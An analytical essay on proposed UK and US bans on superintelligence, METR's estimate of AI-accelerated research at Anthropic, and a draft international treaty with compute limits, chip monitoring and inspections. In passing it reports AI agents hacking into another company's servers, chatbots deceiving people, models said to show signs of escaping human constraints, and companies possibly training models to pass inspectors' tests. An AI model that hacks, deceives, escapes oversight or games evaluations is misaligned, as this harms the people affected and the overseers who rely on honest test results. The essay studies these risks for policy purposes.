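An individual could go to prison for life for developing superintelligence or for automating AI research. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the fine would be $2 billion, which is 2,000 times California's largest fine for a single violation of SB 53. The court would also have to confiscate the model and normally order its destruction.

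The draft gives inspectors unusually strong powers. They could enter a company's premises, run its AI systems and forbid the company to watch the tests, so that it could not train a model to pass them. If a precursor skill approached a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. The draft also binds the Crown, meaning the government itself, and unlike the European Act it does not exempt military uses. These provisions matter because a government can break a ban itself, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly developed biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them.

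The government would have to seek a worldwide ban and convene ministers from different countries in each half of the year. It would also have to prepare plans for superintelligence appearing anywhere and rehearse them every six months. These duties matter because the criminal offences apply only where a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain. The offences could cover Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, but not an American company that designs and trains its models entirely in the United States.

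ControlAI's draft also has slips that parliamentary lawyers would need to correct. For example, the clause that punishes developers for ignoring the required precautions cites the wrong subsection, one about reviewing an official assessment.

### The problem of definition

A comparison with human performance leaves open which humans and which tasks count. Suppose examiners give an AI system 100 tasks, and it beats the average adult on 80 and the best specialist on 30. The system outperforms humans on most tasks, and is therefore illegal, if the standard is the average adult, but it is legal if the standard is the best specialist. If the examiners then replace 40 of the tasks with ones that require physical skill, the system might become legal by both standards without any change to its software, so companies would have a strong incentive to dispute which tasks are included.

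A definition based on power is closer to the harm that legislators fear, but nobody can directly test whether a system meets it, because it would be unsafe to let a system try to defeat the British army. The result would also depend on the army's strength, so a system might count as superintelligence one year and not the next because the government had improved its defences.

Small changes in wording can change which systems a bill covers. An earlier amendment to a cybersecurity bill, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, defined superintelligence as AI that could compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. The word "and" implies that a system had to be able to do all three. One that could escape oversight and disable Britain's defences, but did not affect other countries, might not have qualified.

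Both bills therefore depend in practice on their lists of precursors, which inspectors can at least test for. The American bill would make it illegal to have a system with one of the listed traits. The British draft mainly restricts making systems better at the listed skills, so it would leave most existing models legal but could stop much of their further development. For example, a model that improves at programming usually also improves at finding security flaws. The improvement in finding flaws would create a presumption of substantial risk, though prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had been reckless.

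A company that deliberately trained a model to break into computers on its own would have a weaker defence, even if it wanted to help customers find their security flaws. Under the draft, intending to produce benefits is no excuse. This would prevent companies from disguising dangerous work as useful, but it would also outlaw some work that makes computer networks safer.

### The objection that current models would be illegal

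In Reason on 19 November, Del Schlangen argued that the American bill would criminalise AI that is already in use. Schlangen relied on a press release in which the bill's sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. The bill forbids both abilities. If the sponsors' description is correct, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading laboratories now develop.

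This reading of the text is largely right. The sponsors could respond on research, because a court could decide that a system has the capacity to "automate" AI research only if it can do the whole job without people. Reason accepts that the alternative test, whether AI "greatly" accelerates research, is open to debate. The sponsors would find it harder to answer the criticism on other traits. OpenAI's agents did hack into another company's servers in July. Almost any chatbot can deceive a person if instructed to, so the ban on deception, read literally, would cover nearly all of them.

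The word "possess" makes this worse. Some capable models are free to download, and a student who kept one on a laptop would possess it. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Prosecutors would probably ignore the student, but a law that relies on prosecutors to ignore most violations gives them too much discretion and leaves developers unsure what they may do.

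Sanders and Casar appear to want much of this breadth. Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, where "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal". He told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. On this view, the dangerous traits that today's models already have are a reason for the bill rather than an objection to it. Some people in the industry agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

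That is a reply to people who think the bill is unnecessary, but it does not fix the drafting. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs. If so, Congress should make clear which existing systems people may keep using. It could keep the ban on superintelligence intact and either exempt models already on the market from the ban on precursors or require the new department to set a measurable level for each trait.

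### Whether there is still time

The sponsors in both countries argue that legislators must act before it is too late. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that the longer governments delay international talks, the greater the danger of losing control of AI. The best recent evidence on how much time is left comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data.

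METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

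The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI may improve most easily. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

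A ban on superintelligence would still come before the technology exists, but a ban on AI that speeds up AI research would not, because at least one leading company already benefits from such AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. This suggests that Anthropic did not yet have advanced AI, in the sense of a system able to take decisive power. But METR also thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

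It is much less clear how long the remaining period will last. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings leaves less than a year before full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But researchers may not recognize a bottleneck until they reach it, and the extrapolation is based on one year at one company, so full recursive self-improvement could easily come several years later than it implies.

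Even if the pace stays at only twice its old level, lawmakers will struggle to keep up through ordinary legislation. The EU took about 40 months to turn the proposal for its AI Act into law. In that time, a company working at the new pace would make as much progress as it used to make in 80 months. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Officials would need to measure them to apply either bill's list of precursors.

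Legislatures can move much faster when their members agree, as the British Parliament did in 2001 when it closed the gap in its cloning law. Sanders and Sobel already have texts for their bills, and the American pause would begin at once. Over the next year, a lack of votes is a bigger obstacle for them than a lack of time to write a law.

### A narrower ban on self-improving AI

The day after METR published its assessment, Casar posted "Ban RSI", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. In a podcast released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" on the subject for the new Congress and thought it might attract Republicans. But when the interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the existing bill. Reason notes that the existing bill uses the term once and never defines it.

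A definition is difficult because AI can do anything from correcting a programmer's typing errors to running a whole research project. The British draft has a more precise definition, which forbids work on AI systems that shape the aims, designs or methods of AI research unless a person has specified or approved these before each important stage. The table applies both texts to four simple cases.

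| Case | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| A model could automate AI research, but nobody uses it for that | Illegal | Probably legal |
| AI writes most of the code, and engineers choose every experiment | Illegal if the AI can "greatly" accelerate research | Probably legal |
| AI plans and runs experiments, and a manager approves each stage first | Illegal | Probably legal |
| AI plans and runs experiments without approval | Illegal | Illegal |

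The third case shows a weakness in the British draft. A manager could approve hundreds of plans a day without understanding them, and the company might stay within the law while AI did nearly all the research. For the precursor skills, ControlAI disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its clause on research lacks those words and should include them. The American bill avoids this loophole by banning the capability itself, which is also why it covers so many existing models.

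METR's figures give a rough idea of what a successful ban would achieve. If the old pace of progress is 1 and the new one is 2, AI's contribution to the pace is

0.8 × (2 − 1) = 0.8

Without that help, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 times the old pace. The ban would slow progress considerably but not stop it. It might do more good by preventing the next acceleration, in which better models speed up research further. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, the ban's immediate effect would be very small.

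A narrow bill would be easier to explain than a ban on everything that might lead to superintelligence, and it would not restrict chatbots or medical AI. It would be harder to enforce in one respect, because the forbidden work would happen inside laboratories, on the same computers that companies use for permitted research. Officials would need to see records of which decisions people made and which they left to AI.

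### Public opinion

Polls suggest that a majority would accept a ban in principle, though the best-known ones are older than both bills. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64 percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or not until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60 percent of British adults supported outlawing AI smarter than humans. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American research group, 63 percent of American adults supported such a ban.

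Three surveys agree, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke, but they probably overstate support for these particular bills. Campaigners paid for two of the polls. The American figure, 64 percent, combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would allow superintelligence once it is safe, whereas the Sanders bill would ban it permanently. A short question about smarter-than-human AI also doesn't mention prison sentences, slower medical research or the possibility that China will continue developing it.

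Polls also don't show how much people care. Voters in Graubünden kept cars out for 25 years because they could vote on the ban directly. American and British voters can only choose candidates, who differ on many other subjects. Sanders seems to recognise this. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now."

### The bills' chances

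The American bill has almost no chance in its present form. Cappelletti of the Associated Press says it "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If it passed, President Trump could veto it. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he opposes what he calls a globalist scheme to control AI.

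Some who share the sponsors' concern have withheld full support. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Casar said that some critics, including people in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he also said that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. His point is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address the critics' worry about foreign competitors.

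A less drastic bill, S. 2938, may have better prospects. According to CongressDocket, it would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and help Congress assess the risks of superintelligence, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. This would give legislators evidence before they decide what to ban. Axios sees a possible cross-party alliance in the campaign against data centres, which both Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, support.

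In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of Sobel's bill, and the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government's opposition will probably stop the bill. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains.

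The bill's second reading, its first chance for a full debate, was due on 13 November, but the Commons seems not to have debated it that day. Five days later, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) still described a coming debate as the first on the subject. Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, wants the government to restrict superintelligent AI and seek an international agreement, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026).

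The British government has not ruled out all legislation. In November 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that officials are exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government is struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

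Sobel has presented his bill partly as a way to make ministers confront the question. He belongs to a group of more than 125 parliamentarians who regard superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. He wants Britain to put AI regulation on the agenda in 2027, when it chairs the G20, a forum of major economies that includes the United States and China.

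## What a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need

Both national bills would require their governments to seek a worldwide ban. Veloso's question is hardest to answer here, because a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be enough to overpower humans everywhere. A ban that covered almost every country but not the most reckless builder might fail completely. It would have to bind everyone able to build a superintelligence, including those who don't want to join.

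Proposals for such a treaty go back at least to 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a moratorium modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a plan with numbers, deadlines and penalties. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. They accept large sacrifices because MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Their draft specifies who would have to do what, which makes it a good test of Veloso's question.

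### The draft agreement

The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first Executive Council. A technical body under the council would track chips, oversee data centres and adjust the limits. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The agreement would be openly unequal, but unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would not exempt the countries furthest ahead.

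The draft by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that, so the draft limits compute, which inspectors can measure. It would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's purpose.

| Training | Rule |
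|---|---|
| Over 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Over 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Under 10²² operations | No permission needed |

These limits are severe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review, estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the forbidden level. The American bill's pause starts at 10²⁵ operations. Companies could keep running their existing models, so chatbots would still work, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

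Countries would have 120 days to find and register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared, monitored building. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach the lower limit in

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week

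and the upper limit in about two years. A small unregistered group could therefore do harmless training quickly but would need a lot of patience to do anything forbidden.

### Inspections, research and force

Inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. They could use cameras, power measurements and repeated samples of the declared work. Scher and colleagues concede that the science of checking what chips are doing is young. Where inspectors could not be sure, the owners would have to switch the chips off. The United States and China would each also use their own intelligence services, and people who reported violations could claim asylum.

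A country suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either leading country could block an inspection of its own territory, though its refusal would at least warn the other side. Acheson's answer to Baruch about the veto applies here too, since the agreement would collapse if either country cheated, whatever the voting rules.

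The most intrusive part is a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. By the draft's estimate, the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and probably only hundreds of them are essential. Governments could interview them and keep track of where they work. Szilard's group was even smaller, but his secrecy campaign ended because one laboratory in Paris would not take part. The Soviet germ weapons programme, which was far larger, stayed hidden until one of its senior scientists defected.

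Watching scientists this way could also help a government that wanted to control its citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, the surveillance would do definite harm to guard against a risk that is still distant.

Members would respond to violators first with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The draft justifies these last measures as self-defence under the UN Charter. Many lawyers would dispute this because the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack. The threat of force would also be credible only against weaker countries. Nobody could bomb a data centre in the United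 States or China without risking nuclear war, so the agreement depends on both countries continuing to support it.

The draft concentrates on training because in August 2025 it was reasonable to think that existing models could not do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that models now can. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem and wrote that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. They expected controls on running models to be much harder to verify.

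### Chips and fissile material

People compare AI chips with uranium because both are physical, scarce and hard to make. Nvidia designs most AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies make most of the special memory the chips need. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from a few factories, much as nuclear inspectors follow uranium from declared plants. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

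Large data centres are also easy to find. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them at full power need at least 70 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 60,000 American homes. Scher and colleagues say intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. They also point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's stock, a distinction Groves missed with uranium.

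The comparison between uranium and AI chips fails in several ways. Hardly any civilian businesses depended on uranium when the Baruch Plan was under discussion. AI chips now serve hospitals, banks and hundreds of millions of ordinary users, so inspectors would have to separate forbidden work from permitted work on the same machines. They would also have to find the millions of chips already in use, as well as count the new ones. And a chip can be reused to train another model, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium.

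Software is even harder to contain. Fuchs gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who copies a trained model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's upper limit, and had published many of them for anyone to download. No treaty can recall those copies. The draft restricts further training on them, which is sensible, but inspectors would have to monitor the chips of everyone capable of that training.

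The most important difference is that physics sets a minimum for the uranium in a bomb, while nobody knows of a similar minimum for the compute in a dangerous AI.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a run at the draft's upper limit can achieve what would have taken

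10²⁴ × *r*ᵗ

operations at the start. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, gives a best guess of 10 for *r*, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. At a rate of 10, a run that just meets the limit would match one of 10²⁵ operations after a year and one of 10²⁶ after two. A law that never changed would then permit models about as capable as those from the largest runs of today.

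Other estimates of algorithmic progress change the timetable a great deal. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of 3× per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60× by looking at the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis | Time until a run at the limit matches one of 10²⁶ today |
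|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 2 years |
| 50 times | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.2 years |
| 60 times | MIRI's catch-up estimate | 1.1 years |

Officials could lower the limit to keep up. The draft lets the head of the technical body do so immediately for thirty days, after which the council must agree. But at a rate of 10 a year, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ operations to 10²² within two years, and 16 H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week. By then, governments would be policing equipment that a small firm can afford. The draft is already a year old, so by the same estimate its limit should now be 10²³ to be as strict as intended.

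This is the reason for the ban on research. If it worked, *r* would fall towards 1 and the limit would last. A low limit might also weaken more slowly than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gain to two improvements that help large training runs far more than small ones. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over ten years may have been only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for progress overall.

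That evidence comes from experiments far smaller than the runs a treaty would cover, and it doesn't account for improvements in training data. Epoch AI suspects that much of the recent progress comes from better data, including text that stronger models generate to train weaker ones. An agreement that lets people keep running strong models would leave this source of improvement available unless inspectors excluded it from the approved methods.

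Even though a fixed limit would weaken as methods improved, it would still hold AI back considerably. The compute in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If that continued for two years without a treaty, and methods improved tenfold a year, the largest runs would achieve what takes 2.5 × 10²⁹ operations today. With the fixed limit, they would achieve what takes 10²⁶, which is 2,500 times less. But the limit would need constant revision, and two governments would have to agree on each change.

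### Washington, Beijing and the United Nations

Neither government is close to agreeing. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), though he promised that the Justice Department would watch AI closely. Four days later, after a three-day summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping, he said he would rather not combine AI efforts with China. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

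His administration has taken two smaller steps. It agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and it signed an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The hotline is the more useful step towards a treaty, because Scher and colleagues also propose starting with information exchange and adding restrictions later.

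Trump's argument about leading resembles American thinking in 1946, when Groves's forecast of a twenty-year nuclear monopoly made an agreement seem unnecessary. The present American lead in AI is much shorter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, the United States has less to lose from an agreement than Trump suggests, though it would still give up an advantage.

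Chinese officials have used stronger language about the danger. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post that month. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life, according to the news site ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

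An essay in a Chinese party journal shows that officials are allowed to discuss the danger openly, but it does not commit China to limiting training or admitting foreign inspectors. China might gain from the draft agreement, since a low limit on training would erase most of the American lead, but its government would have to open its data centres to Americans. A register of every large data centre would also show an enemy what to attack. Soviet leaders had the same fear about the survey proposed in the Baruch Plan.

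UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked the leading countries to share information about safety risks and proposed a common framework for managing them. He relied on a new report from a UN scientific panel about the attack on Hugging Face. The report warns of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026). The Security Council was due to discuss controls the next day, but the United States and China can each veto any binding decision there. The UN can therefore supply shared evidence and a place to negotiate, but it cannot impose a ban on either country.

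### Companies that slow down by themselves

Each AI company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which some 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. In September, Amodei called for the industry to improve its models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh's newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026).

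On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

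Anthropic's six-week pause of one large training run probably delays dangerous capabilities very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's model estimate of a median delay of two to three days, and adds that this is probably slightly too low. That is about 5 to 7 percent of the pause. Anthropic continued the research that makes later models better while the training run was stopped.

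Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on stronger AI. The AI Futures Project expects this to matter more if the company keeps doing it, because it would slow the loop in which AI helps build better AI. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not independent support for the project's view. Neither estimate accounts for the possibility that other companies will copy Anthropic, as Amodei hopes.

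Companies that try to slow down together also face a legal risk. On 18 September 2026, six days after the public show of agreement, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

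The subscribers may well lose, since American courts require proof of an agreement, and rivals can reach the same opinion separately. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage the coordination that would make a slowdown effective. Most of the experts consulted for *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A statute would be a cleaner solution, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired.

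### Few builders, for now

One reply to Veloso is that a ban need not bind the whole world, because most countries cannot build advanced AI. This is true today. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover nearly all of the immediate danger. They could then use their control of chips and markets to bring in other countries, much as the ozone treaty used trade to do so.

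The cost of reaching a dangerous level of capability falls over time, so more developers can afford it. Suppose that level costs $500 million in compute today. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the cost is $50 million after one year, $5 million after two and $500,000 after three, even if chips get no cheaper. If it falls threefold a year, the cost after three years is about $19 million, which hundreds of companies could pay. The reply therefore supports acting early but gives little reason to expect a treaty between two countries to be enough for long.

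### What a delay is worth

A second reply is that a ban can do good even if somebody eventually breaks it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project accepts that people cannot prevent superintelligence forever and proposes delaying it to 2040. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence built now would have a 20 percent chance of escaping control, and that safety research halves the chance every five years. If a ban held for five years before somebody broke it, the chance would fall to 10 percent.

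| Delay for every builder | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 19.98 percent |
| 2 years | 15 percent |
| 5 years | 10 percent |
| 15 years | 2.5 percent |

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Lifland thinks many years are necessary. They disagree about how quickly safety research would produce useful results, and history provides little evidence about that.

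The table assumes that everyone waits. If a careful company pauses for two years and is overtaken by a careless rival with a 40 percent chance of losing control, the pause has made things worse. Amodei (2026) makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This is a strong objection to a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one to an agreement that China has joined and that American inspectors can check.

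People also have to use the time a delay gives them. In the four years between the first American atomic bomb and the first Soviet one, the two governments worked on building weapons and failed to agree on how to control them. A delay for AI would need to come with money for safety research and a date for negotiations.

### National law before a treaty

Governments have sometimes restricted something at home before agreeing to a treaty on it. The United States banned most CFC sprays nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and gave up biological weapons before the treaty banning them. A national law on AI could create the register of chips, the inspectors and the legal powers that a treaty would need. American officials can already act quickly. In June 2026, according to Parekh, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

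An American law would also reach beyond American territory, because Nvidia is an American company and foreign chip factories depend on American technology. This is a better answer to Veloso than a purely domestic ban, but export controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and one is already emerging. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the controls. Chinese leaders could see this proposal much as Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan, as a request for cooperation from a rival determined to stay ahead.

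The precedents for acting alone are also easier cases, because the United States lost relatively little by giving up CFC sprays and germ weapons. If it paused AI development completely, it could lose its lead within about six months. Lifland would still begin with a pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would resume development as slowly as possible if negotiations failed. That plan depends on an American government that is willing to stop an industry and to judge honestly whether the talks have failed.

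Congress could reduce the risk by starting with the least burdensome measures. Chip registration, inspections and limits on using AI to automate AI research could begin at once, while the strictest limits on training would take effect only when China and other named countries adopted the same ones. The Montreal Protocol also took effect only once enough countries had ratified it. But a country can use such a condition to avoid acting. In 1907 Germany made its support for the ban on dropping bombs from balloons depend on everyone agreeing, and then did not join.
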